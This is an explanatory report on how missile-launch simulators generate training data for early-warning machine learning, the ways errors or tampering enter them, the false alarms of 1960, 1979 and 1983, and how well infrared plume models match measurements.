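# The integrity of simulators that generate missile-launch training data

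## How simulated missile launches become training data

A missile-launch simulator is a program that calculates, from physical equations and input data, how a missile would fly and what a satellite or radar would record of it. Engineers have long used such programs to design sensors and rehearse with warning crews. They now also use them to produce training data for machine learning, in which a computer adjusts its own rules to fit many examples. Missile warning depends on simulated examples more than most fields do because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, the event that matters most.

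A simulator has integrity if its results are accurate enough for their purpose and nobody has secretly changed them. A model trained only on those results learns any errors in them. The US Defense Department (called the Department of War in its recent documents) has rules for checking simulations before officials rely on them. It is less clear whether those rules also protect training data.

### What a warning system has to decide

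An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Within the first few minutes, an early-warning system must determine whether a launch has happened, where it happened, how many missiles were fired and of what kind, and roughly where they are heading. The system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing an attack.

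Infrared satellites normally detect a launch first, by the rocket's hot exhaust plume. The US military calls this continuous watch overhead persistent infrared (OPIR). Its first satellites for the job, the Defense Support Program, were launched from 1970, and the last two retired in September 2026, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. In the successor system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, scanning sensors in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, provide strategic warning, while sensors in long elliptical orbits watch for submarine launches from the North Pole region. Ground radars detect the missile minutes later, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it has climbed. Even an object 500 km up is hidden from them beyond about 2,600 km. The US Upgraded Early Warning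 Radars detect and track ballistic missiles (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025).

Infrared launch detection requires a very low false-alarm rate. A sensor that takes an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels every ten seconds produces about 36 billion pixels a day, nearly all of them empty. A detector that wrongly flagged one empty pixel in a billion would still produce about 36 false detections a day. This is one reason warning software looks for a bright point that persists and moves plausibly over many images, and why it needs good examples of both launches and everything that resembles them.

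Some measured examples exist. Albon notes that the old satellites detected the missiles Iraq fired in 1991, and their sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which are useful examples of what is not a launch. Missile tests and space launches add more. But the launches come one or a few at a time, often from known sites, and governments keep most of the recordings secret. None of the recordings shows hundreds of missiles rising together from an adversary's silos. No recordings exist for a sensor that has not yet flown. Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation* describes developers who tuned their processing software before a satellite sensor's launch in 2022, using images from ASSET, an Air Force simulator of infrared satellite images.

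The shortage extends well beyond sensor images. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. They meant the political and military signs before a launch, which are harder to recognise than a plume because a plume obeys known physics. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024) lists the lack of good-quality data among the factors that could slow the adoption of AI in the nuclear field. According to *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021), synthetic data (examples that a program constructs) are the only realistic way to train on the rare, high-intensity conventional wars that matter most.

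It is not publicly known how much operational warning systems already rely on models trained this way. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that outsiders do not know how any specific country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. But the US military is publicly known to pay for the tools, and Space Systems Command lists missile tracking and AI training among ASSET's uses.

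### One launch, from flight path to labelled image

The simulation of a launch begins with the flight path. A well-documented public program for this step is the one Forden (2007), in *GUI Missile Flyout*, wrote for analysts outside government. It adds up the forces on the missile at each moment. While the missile is climbing straight up, and leaving out the rotation of the Earth, the sum is

m·a = T − m·g − ½·ρ·C·A·v²

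where m is the missile's mass, a its acceleration, T the thrust of the engine, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s² near the ground), ρ the density of the air, C the drag coefficient (a number that depends on the missile's shape and speed), A its cross-sectional area and v its speed. The program works out the acceleration, updates the speed, uses the speed to update the position, moves the clock forward by one second and starts again. The mass falls as fuel burns, the air thins with height, and a small tilt of the thrust turns the missile towards its target.

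By Forden's figures, the Scud-B, a Soviet short-range missile, burns 3,699 kg of propellant in 75 seconds with a specific impulse of 230 seconds. Specific impulse measures how much thrust an engine gets from burning propellant at a given rate, and here it gives a thrust of about 111,000 newtons. At lift-off the missile weighs 5,897 kg including its payload, so it accelerates at about 9 m/s². Just before burnout the same thrust pushes only 2,198 kg. If an analyst set the specific impulse 5 percent too high, the thrust would also be 5 percent too high. Gravity would be unchanged, so the missile would leave the pad with about 10 percent too much acceleration.

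Forden acknowledges several simplifications in the program. It uses the same drag curve for every missile, whatever its shape. It omits lift, the sideways force on a body that flies at an angle to the air. It also doesn't model bending forces, so when it searches for the longest range, it may tip a slow missile over faster than a real airframe could withstand.

A plume model then estimates how much infrared light the exhaust gives off during each second of powered flight, based on the type of propellant, the rate at which the engine burns it, and the missile's speed and altitude. Brightness does not simply follow thrust, because in thick air unburnt fuel in the exhaust keeps burning with the surrounding oxygen and adds heat. Higher up, this effect dies away and the plume expands to a far larger size in the thin air. When the engine stops, the light drops almost to nothing. A wrong flight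 path produces a wrong brightness curve even if the plume model is perfect, because the model receives the wrong altitude and speed.

Between the plume and the satellite lies the atmosphere, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the light. These are also the main gases in many rocket exhausts, so absorption is strongest at just those wavelengths where the plume shines. The light that arrives is

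E = J·τ / R²

where E is the power falling on each square metre at the satellite, J the plume's radiant intensity (the power it sends out per unit of solid angle in the satellite's direction), τ the fraction that gets through the air and R the distance. With round figures chosen only for illustration, say a million watts per steradian, half of it lost on the way, and a distance of 38,000 km, E comes to about a third of a billionth of a watt per square metre. Clouds can push τ close to zero until the missile has climbed above them.

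The optics then spread this light into a small blur, and a grid of detectors turns it into electric charge. Sinn's *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes the targets as "unresolved": they have no visible shape, fill very few pixels and can look just like sensor noise. Part of the noise is unavoidable. If light from the ground puts an average of a million electrons into a pixel, the count will vary randomly by about a thousand, the square root of the average, from one image to the next. A missile that adds 10,000 electrons stands out from this variation, but one that adds only 300 is hidden by it. A good sensor model also includes dead pixels, satellite jitter and the rounding of each charge to a whole number. Mobility Engineering's *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors* describes a component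 of ASSET that covers the detector grid and its electronics.

The simulator produces an image, or more often a sequence of images, that combines the missile, background and noise. It also records a truth label, the correct answer for that example. Because the simulator placed the missile in the scene, it can list exactly which pixels contain the missile, at what time, and what type of missile it was. A person labelling real recordings could only estimate these details, and could not do so at all for the faintest targets. The developer then runs the program thousands more times, varying the missile, launch site, weather or season.

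### The same launch on radar

A radar supplies its own illumination, and the strength of the echo follows from the radar equation. In its common form, for a radar that sends and receives with the same antenna, it reads

Pᵣ = Pₜ·G²·λ²·σ / ((4π)³·R⁴·L)

Here Pᵣ is the power received and Pₜ the power transmitted. G is the antenna's gain, the factor by which it concentrates power in one direction compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. λ is the wavelength, R the distance to the target, and L a factor of one or more for losses in the equipment and the air. σ is the radar cross section, a measure in square metres of how strongly an object reflects radar back to the receiver.

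Pᵣ falls with the fourth power of R because the signal spreads out twice. On the way out, the power per square metre falls with the square of the distance. The target reflects part of that power, and the reflection weakens by the same rule on the way back, so a target at twice the distance returns a sixteenth of the power. Whether the radar can detect the echo depends on how Pᵣ compares with the receiver's noise power, N = k·Tₛ·B, where k is Boltzmann's constant, Tₛ is the system noise temperature in kelvin and B is the bandwidth.

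Most of these symbols describe properties of the radar that its builders can measure, but the cross section, σ, is a property of the other side's missile. It depends only loosely on physical size and can change many times over as an object turns, because reflections from different parts of the surface reinforce or cancel each other. A simulator computes σ from a three-dimensional model of the target, and small features such as a fin, a seam or a coating can change the result considerably. If the computed σ is twice the true value, the simulated echo is twice as strong as it should be, and matches what the real missile would return from about 84 percent of the distance.

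To make a training example, the simulator moves the target along its computed path and works out its radar cross-section, σ, for the radar's viewing angle at each moment. It then applies the radar equation, adds noise and unwanted echoes, and attaches a label such as warhead, spent rocket stage or debris.

### How a model learns from the examples

A detector answers whether and where there is a missile; a classifier answers what type it is. In modern practice both are often neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training starts with these at more or less random values. The network receives an image and gives each pixel a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pixel contains a missile. A loss function then scores the estimate against the truth label y, which is 1 for missile and 0 for background. A common choice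 is

loss = −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

For a pixel that contains a missile, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program slightly changes every adjustable number in the model to lower the total loss, and repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling.

The method can generate its examples during training. *Improved Background Estimation for Gas Plume Identification in Hyperspectral Images* (2024), which is about gas clouds rather than rockets, trains a network on spectra that a formula computes from the gas's emission, the air's transmission and the background. One multiplier in the formula strengthens or weakens the gas signal, so the network trains on both easy and hard cases.

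The loss function compares the network's output only with the simulator's label for the simulator's image, so a network can bring the loss close to zero on images that no satellite would ever record. Young, Steward and Gross (2017) write in *Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing*, the original paper on ASSET, that synthetic data give full knowledge of the truth, but analysis with them is meaningful only if they represent what real sensors collect.

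Testing on more simulated data does not reveal a simulator's mistakes, because the test data contains the same mistakes. Take a classifier that tells missiles apart by burn time, which a satellite can measure by timing the plume from start to end. Forden's table gives 75 seconds for the Scud-B and 90 for the Al Hussein, Iraq's extended version, so the classifier would learn to separate them at around 82 seconds. Suppose that real Scud-Bs burned for 85 seconds. The classifier would score perfectly on every simulated test but label every real Scud-B an Al Hussein. In explaining "garbage in, garbage out", *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that only someone who can check outputs against some ground truth can recognise bad ones. The difference between a model's performance on simulated data and on measured data is called the simulation-to-reality gap, and measuring it requires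 at least some measured data.

### Where an error can enter

Each step in making a training example can go wrong separately. In the table, parameters are the constants that a simulator uses in every run, and input data describe the missile, place and weather of a single run.

| Place | What it contains | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The equations and the steps that solve them | A drag term with the wrong sign, so that air speeds the missile up |
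| Parameters | Drag curve, absorption of light by gases | Air that is too transparent, so that plumes look too bright at low altitude |
| Input data | Masses, burn times, shapes, weather | A burn time of 75 seconds for a missile that burns for 85 |
| Sensor model | Optics, detectors, noise | Too little noise, so that faint launches stand out only in simulation |
| Choice of scenarios | Which missiles, sites, seasons and backgrounds to run | No launches under cloud and no forest fires |
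| Stored output | Finished images and labels, before training | Labels that are one image out of step, or files that someone has edited |

The choice of scenarios, unlike the other stages, has little physics behind it. Gravity constrains a flight path, but no equation gives the number of missiles an adversary would fire, from where, or with what decoys. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* quotes a warning by Zhang that where simulations "do not even have physics to fall back on", they may match the world so poorly that algorithms trained on them are useless. Stored output has a separate weakness, because the files can change after the run even if the simulator is faultless.

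Errors in a simulator can come from miscalibration, omission or tampering. Miscalibration is an unintended error in the simulator's equations, parameters or input data. Omission means that the simulator leaves out something real. Forden's declared omission of lift matters for the Al Hussein, which tended to come down at large and changing angles, producing lift forces that scattered its impact points widely. Other omissions are things that nobody thought of. Tampering is a deliberate, concealed change to a simulator, its inputs or its output.

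A wrong number in a simulator's files could come from miscalibration or tampering, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. The two call for looking in different places. Honest errors occur regardless of what anyone checks, so comparison with measured data has a fair chance of exposing them. A competent saboteur would put the error where no measured data exist, or keep it small enough to pass for ordinary inaccuracy. An omission is hard to find by reading the code because there is no faulty line.

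Outside inspection would help with all of these, but it is often impossible. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) trains a classifier of aerial targets on simulated flight paths because real data are scarce and sensitive. It says that earlier studies in the field do not explain how they generated their data or under what conditions.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

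The Defense Department checks simulations through verification, validation, and accreditation (VV&A). Verification determines whether a simulator does what its developer specified. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a given use. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

A bus company might buy a program to predict journey times, specified to divide the distance by the average speed and add 30 seconds for each stop. To verify the program, someone works out a few routes by hand and checks that the program gives the same answers. To validate it, someone times real bus journeys and finds that the predictions are within two minutes on weekday mornings but far off in snow. The measured times are the referent, the measured data or established knowledge that one compares a simulator against. The manager then accredits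 the program for printing the weekday timetable, but not for planning ambulance routes. The program could also pass verification and fail validation if the specified 30 seconds per stop was a bad guess.

How accurate a missile simulator must be also depends on its purpose. Many simulators have treated the Earth as flat and motionless. Forden calculated that a Scud-B flies 288 km eastward and 282 km westward, so the Earth's rotation hardly affects its range. The North Korean Taepodong I flies 2,349 km eastward and 2,174 km westward. A flat-Earth program might be acceptable for the Scud but misplace the Taepodong I by a hundred kilometres or so.

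Verification needs only the program and its specification, but validation needs a real-world reference for comparison, and none exists for a large attack. Validators can compare one simulated plume with a recorded test launch, or one computed radar return with a measurement of a real object. They have to infer whether the simulator combines these parts correctly when two hundred missiles rise through broken cloud.

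## The false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1983

In 1960 an American radar reported the rising Moon as a missile threat, and in 1983 Soviet satellites reported sunlit clouds as missile launches. In both cases, the developers had overlooked a natural phenomenon. The 1979 false alarm occurred when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American displays. Engineers wrote the detection rules for these systems without machine learning, so the incidents bear on trained models only by analogy.

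### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

The first radar of the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System stood near Thule, in north-west Greenland. In November 1957, the Air Force required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the Moon.

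Each of Thule's four huge antennas swept two flat fans of radar energy across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A climbing missile would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer would use its position, course and speed to estimate its path and landing point. The planners also wanted tracking radars, which could follow a single suspicious object and so reduce false alarms. Money was short, and Thule began work without one. Its first was not complete until July 1961.

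On 5 October 1960, within days of the radar site's opening, the warning display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The radar was receiving echoes from the rising Moon.

The radar equation shows how the Moon, 384,000 km away, could produce a usable echo. The Moon is about 83 times as far away as the edge of the radar's range, roughly 4,600 km, and the fourth-power law weakens its echo by a factor of about 47 million. But its radar cross section is around 7 percent of the area of its disc, or some 660 billion square metres. Its echo could therefore be as strong as that of an object at the edge of the radar's range with a cross section of 14,000 square metres, far larger than any warhead's. The true figure would be lower because a short pulse does not light up the whole Moon at once.

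The Moon's distance should still have distinguished it from a missile, since its echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return and a missile's takes a few hundredths of a second. But a radar that sends many pulses a second can match a late echo to a more recent pulse and calculate a distance that is far too short. The official histories do not describe this step, but it is the usual reason a very distant object looks close on radar. The engineers also had little experience with echoes from the Moon. In April 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office noted that a radar echo from the Moon had been remarkable only a few years earlier, whereas such echoes were now "numerous and powerful" (DDR&E, 1961).

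The staff at NORAD dismissed the alarm because the computer predicted no impacts. It would have predicted landing points for missiles heading for North America, but it gave none for the Moon. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a once-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Defense Department, gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles, also treated the alarm as false. Neither history records how long the staff took to dismiss it.

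Wainstein and colleagues place the Moon echoes in one radar fan, but Ray places them in the lower fan and then, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. The Moon climbs by no more than about 3.5 degrees an hour at Thule's latitude, so 20 minutes looks too short for it to get from one fan to the other, and that detail of Ray's account may be wrong. Either way, a missile would have crossed the gap between the fans in a minute or two.

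Popular accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the radar signalled a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of incoming missiles. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD officer named Slemon called off the alert because he reasoned that the Soviet Union would not strike its own leader, who was then in New York. The two official histories contain none of these details. They explain the dismissal of the alarm by the missing impact predictions, which would have been reason enough without Slemon's inference.

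Engineers then changed the system so that Moon echoes no longer reached the computer. Electrical interference from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment used to service the receivers caused more false alarms. The Air Force fitted suppressors to the vehicles and confined the test equipment to screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at a sister site in Alaska until a modification in July 1961 stopped them.

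Each of these fixes addressed one cause after it had already triggered a false alarm. A simulator written to the 1957 requirement would have included meteors and atmospheric effects but not the Moon, so a network trained on its output would not have encountered a moonrise until it was in service.

### Sunlight on high clouds, 1983

Infrared satellites can mistake a wider range of natural objects for missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the American satellites compared each infrared signal with signals recorded from earlier Soviet launches. Other phenomena in the air and on the ground gave similar signals. The senators called the balance between missed launches and needless detections a continuing problem. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America,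 in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. The American system relied on people to sort out these cases and on radar as a check, because radar detects a missile's body rather than its heat.

The Soviet Union had a similar arrangement when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov took charge of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow on the night of 25–26 September 1983. The main expert account, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), places the alarm shortly after midnight, in a period of high tension over American plans to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Geoffrey Forden also wrote the public flight-path program described earlier.

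The computer reported one Minuteman missile launched from the United States, and then four more. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov later said he doubted the warning mainly because a real American attack would have come as a barrage, not as five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He reported a malfunction.

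Petrov made this judgement before there was any proof. The blog Mysterious Files PH (2021) quotes him as recalling that 23 minutes went by before it was clear that nothing had happened. That figure comes from one man's memory, reported in a weak source, but it fits a missile flight of about half an hour. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and Soviet officers had procedures for verifying an alert before anyone acted on it, although some retellings credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war.

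Investigators eventually traced the alarm to one satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, according to Russia Matters. The Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising plume would stand out against dark space. The date was close to the autumn equinox, according to the blog account, and the Sun and some high clouds were positioned so that the light reached the satellite's sensors. The highest clouds lie above most of the water vapour that normally hides such reflections.

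Programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The authorities kept the incident secret until the early 1990s, and public knowledge of it comes largely from Petrov's recollections and later reconstructions. There is no published Soviet report comparable to the American records of 1960 and 1979, so the exact rule that failed and the one that replaced it are less certain than the general cause.

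The designers at Thule left an entire object off their list. Sunlit clouds are a subtler problem, because a simulator can model the Sun, clouds and a satellite correctly without ever producing this image. Someone has to run it with the three in the right positions, on the right date and at the right hour, so the error is in the choice of scenarios.

### A simulated attack on live displays, 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers in NORAD's underground command post at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, displayed a mass missile attack. The data came from a simulated Soviet attack used to test NORAD's new computer system, the 427M.

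The best contemporary account of the 1979 alarm is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that the operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious, and that they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the unmistakable signs of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. As one would expect of a good test, engineers had written the scenario to resemble the data that the system would receive in a war, so once it was on the live display, nothing on it showed that the attack was false. The Thule alarm arose because the designers' understanding of the world was incomplete, whereas in 1979 a more realistic simulation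 made the error harder to recognise.

The staff recognised the false alarm by checking the sensors. The satellites were working normally and detected no launches. The radars were also working and detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on the way. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre received some sensor data without going through NORAD's computers, and officers there noticed the mismatch in less than a minute. By Brown's account, a conference of senior officers judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident no attack was under way. The two accounts may be timing from different starting points.

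During the 1979 false alarm, NORAD launched ten fighter aircraft, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The collection also includes the account that Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, heard from Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In that account, an aide telephoned Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. One minute before he meant to call the president, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

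Accounts differ on the number of missiles displayed. Brown's figure of more than 200 covers only missiles from submarines, while a later posting by the National Security Archive gives 1,400 missiles. The accounts conflict more seriously on what the military did. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a Space Force base, writes that command centres notified the president and began to posture nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, and in Gates's story, too, the call to the president never took place. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the event to Carter, who would have known whether he had been called.

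Nobody established exactly how the scenario reached the display. Newspapers reported, from Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Smith writes that testers ran the scenario on the operational system when they should have used an offline backup. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that engineers could not reproduce the precise failure of the Message Generator Recorder, the device involved. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

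NORAD officers told Senator Hart that before the alarm they had asked for a separate computer for testing, and that the request had failed for lack of funds. Afterward, the Defense Department forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Brown told Carter that this had made a recurrence impossible.

Warning systems treated test data as real twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, engineers were testing a new radar in the western United States with simulated targets when its computer identified one as real and passed it to NORAD. On 6 March, during a planned test of the satellite warning system, someone set a switch wrongly at a ground station in Australia, and test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' memo attributes the mistake to the operator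 in Australia, but a Pentagon memo of the same day attributes it to a wrong order from an operator at Buckley, in Colorado.

These two errors did little harm because people were prepared for them, although the preparations did not keep simulated data out of the live system. A general was monitoring each test, and on 6 March the organisers had also notified every user 72 hours ahead and switched on warning lights in the NORAD command post. Staff recognised both errors within minutes and no forces reacted.

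In June 1980 a faulty chip exposed a related weakness in how NORAD checked its communication lines. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and Strategic Air Command's bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then switched to test messages in a different format with no space for a number of missiles, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

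Testing was not fully separated from the live system until September 1980, when a test centre began operating outside Cheyenne Mountain. The $16 million centre reproduced the functions of the 427M on its own computers, and Hart and Goldwater describe it as "electrically and physically separated" from the live system. GAO concluded that false alerts like the one in November 1979 should not recur because software was no longer tested on the operational computers.

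A separate copy of the central system in another building protected NORAD's central computers, but it would not have prevented the two errors of March 1980, which started in a radar's own computer and at a satellite ground station. Simulated data needs a barrier at every point where it can enter the warning system, including the sensor sites. In September 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its false reports, but that the false reports had not stopped.

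## Infrared plume models and the NFIRE satellite

A simulator can model a missile inaccurately, and for an infrared satellite the most important quantity is the brightness of the plume. Engineers cannot determine it from measurements alone, because a motor on a test stand stays at one altitude and does not move. *Static versus Dynamic Plume Infrared Signature Measurements and Simulations* (Rialland, Langlois and colleagues, 2022) explains that they need simulation to work out the effects of speed and altitude.

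### How programs compute a plume's brightness

*Recent Advances in Research on Solid Rocket Propulsion* (Fabignon, Anthoine and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical chain of programs, used at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. One program calculates which gases the propellant produces in the combustion chamber, and another calculates the flight path. A flow program then calculates the temperature, pressure and composition at each point of the plume, and a radiation program adds up the infrared light.

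*Numerical Investigation of Exhaust Plume Radiative Transfer Phenomena* (Ebrahimi and Kawasaki, 1998) gives example starting figures for the Titan II, an American liquid-fuelled missile. The gas leaves the nozzles at 1,920 K and about 2,780 metres per second. By weight it is 41 percent nitrogen, 35 percent water vapour, 18 percent carbon dioxide and 4 percent carbon monoxide. Water vapour and carbon dioxide give off most of the infrared light, in bands near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, and nitrogen gives off almost none. Many solid propellants contain aluminium powder, which burns to particles of aluminium oxide. These particles often make up more than 30 percent of the combustion products by weight, and they glow over a wide range of wavelengths.

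For a layer of gas at a single temperature, the brightness at one wavelength is

L = B·(1 − e^(−κ·s)), with B = (2hc²/λ⁵) / (e^(hc/(λkT)) − 1)

where L is the brightness, λ the wavelength, T the temperature, s the thickness of the layer, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. κ is the absorption coefficient, which depends on how much water vapour, carbon dioxide and other absorbing gas the layer contains. Where a gas does not absorb, κ is zero and the gas emits nothing. The program divides the plume into small cells, applies the formula to each and subtracts whatever the cells in front absorb. Temperature sits inside an exponential, so errors in it grow. At 2.7 micrometres, a program that makes gas at 1,920 K 5 percent too hot makes it 15 percent too bright.

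The plume's temperature is hard to predict because of afterburning, in which the exhaust burns again in the outside air. Most rockets carry more fuel than their oxidiser can consume, so carbon monoxide and hydrogen leave the nozzle unburnt. When these gases ignite, they heat the plume and produce more carbon dioxide and water vapour.

*A Study on the Influence of Flight Parameters on Two-Phase Flow* (2025) simulated afterburning for a small solid motor. Between sea level and 10 km, the start of the afterburning zone moved from 12 to 21 nozzle widths behind the motor, and the peak brightness rose slightly, from 9.4 to 10.1 megawatts per square metre. Speed had a larger effect, cutting the peak at 5 km from 10.0 at Mach 1 to 4.5 at Mach 5, because fast air cools the plume and less oxygen reaches its core. The study gives two values for the peak at Mach 1 and 5 km, 9.7 from the altitude runs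 and 10.0 from the speed runs. This 3 percent gap may come from a modelling choice, since the altitude runs simulated a larger region of air.

Afterburning stops when the air becomes too thin, but programs differ in when they predict this will happen. Calhoon and Kenzakowski (2000), in *Flowfield and Radiation Analysis of Missile Exhaust Plumes*, traced much of the difference to turbulence. Simpler codes compute the rate of burning from the average temperature at each point. Real exhaust contains hot and cool pockets, and the hot ones burn so much faster that the overall rate is higher than the average temperature implies. For example, if a reaction's rate varied as e^(−15,000/T), gas that spent half its time at 800 K and half at 1,200 K would burn about six times as fast as gas at a steady 1,000 K.

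Calhoon and Kenzakowski simulated a generic booster with two methods, one using average temperatures and one including fluctuations. The results were close at 25 km. At 35 km, the flame was almost out in the average-temperature simulation but still burning in the one with fluctuations, where the plume far behind the missile was about 150 K hotter. For gas near 1,000 K, an extra 150 K doubles the emission at 2.7 micrometres.

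The programs also have to compute how the plume grows with altitude. At 47 km, the Titan II's exhaust leaves the nozzle at about 900 times the pressure of the surrounding air. Higher still, the gas is too thin for the ordinary equations of fluid flow, so the programs have to track samples of individual molecules and their collisions, a method called Direct Simulation Monte Carlo. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Plume Signature Research Enables Missile Defense* (2006) describes university and Air Force work to improve this method.

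Air absorbs infrared light at the wavelengths a missile's plume emits, but some of the light still reaches the satellite because the hot molecules in the plume emit over wider bands than cold air absorbs. A satellite observing in a strong absorption band detects little light from the ground or low sunlit clouds, but it also cannot detect a missile until the missile has climbed above most of the water vapour.

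### The American codes

The Standard Plume Flowfield code (SPF) computes the exhaust flow, and the Standardized Infrared Radiation Model (SIRRM) computes the light the exhaust gives off. SPIRITS, which the contractor ATA Engineering maintains, combines the plume with the vehicle body and predicts the brightness at the source and at the observer. MODTRAN, which the Air Force developed with the company Spectral Sciences, is the usual program for computing atmospheric absorption. Other software, such as ASSET, turns brightness into images.

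These programs are not fully independent of one another. *Aircraft Engine Exhaust Plume Phenomenology Modeling Improvements*, from the Defense Department information centre DSIAC, reports that SPIRITS incorporates SPF and that the original exhaust model for the F-16C fighter was a simplified version of SPF. It adds that the developers of many government tools for aircraft exhaust simplified the physics because computers were slow at the time.

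### How well predictions match measurements

Most published comparisons of plume models with measurements describe the agreement in words or as curves on a graph. Bobba (1991), in *Measurements and predictions of vacuum core infrared radiation*, compared the second versions of SPF and SIRRM with the measured spectrum of a small solid motor. Agreement was excellent except between 1 and 2.25 micrometres, where aluminium oxide particles emit most of the light. Bobba suggested that the standard optical data for aluminium oxide understated how much the particles in this motor absorb, and therefore emit. The error could therefore lie in the table of material properties rather than in the flow calculation.

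Ebrahimi and Kawasaki tested how the missile's shape affects the plume. Their measurements came from a small six-nozzle engine fired in a chamber at the air pressure found at an altitude of 10 km. Many programs replace a cluster of nozzles with a single nozzle of equivalent thrust and leave out the missile's body. With that shortcut, the simulated plume's brightness peaked about a foot behind the nozzles and quickly faded. The measured brightness peaked at about the same place but stayed near its peak for the first four to five feet. When the simulation included all six nozzles and the base of the missile, it followed the measurements, because the base held the flame in place. Ebrahimi and Kawasaki had not expected the body to matter so far downstream. However, they scaled each curve to its own peak, so the test compared only how brightness varied along the plume and could not show an error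 in total brightness.

Flight data are scarcer. *Infrared signature modelling of a rocket jet plume* (Rialland, Guy and colleagues, 2016) compares ONERA's chain with Canadian measurements of a Black Brant, a solid-fuel research rocket that flew from White Sands, New Mexico, in 1997. Fabignon and colleagues present the comparison for only one altitude, 7.9 km, and call the agreement good but give no percentage. For solid-fuel plumes at high altitude, *High Altitude Radiation Simulation* (2017) identifies only one experiment with radiation data, a flight at 100 to 115 km whose instruments recorded ultraviolet light.

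Calhoon and Kenzakowski write that engineering codes typically underestimate afterburning near the altitude where it stops. Real plumes would then be brighter than the simulated ones and easier to detect, but a classifier that identified missiles by the altitude at which their plumes fade would still misidentify them. Some real plumes also go out abruptly, which neither of the two methods reproduced.

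### What analysts must guess about foreign missiles

An American developer can look up an American rocket's propellant and dimensions. For a foreign missile, an analyst has to estimate them, and the comparisons above indicate which estimates matter:

| Input | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Ratio of fuel to oxidiser | How much unburnt gas is left for afterburning |
| Aluminium content and particle size | Brightness at the shorter infrared wavelengths |
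| Chamber pressure and nozzle shape | Temperature and pressure at the nozzle exit |
| Number of nozzles and shape of the base | How long afterburning lasts along the plume |
| Speed at each altitude | Cooling by the air, and the altitude at which afterburning stops |

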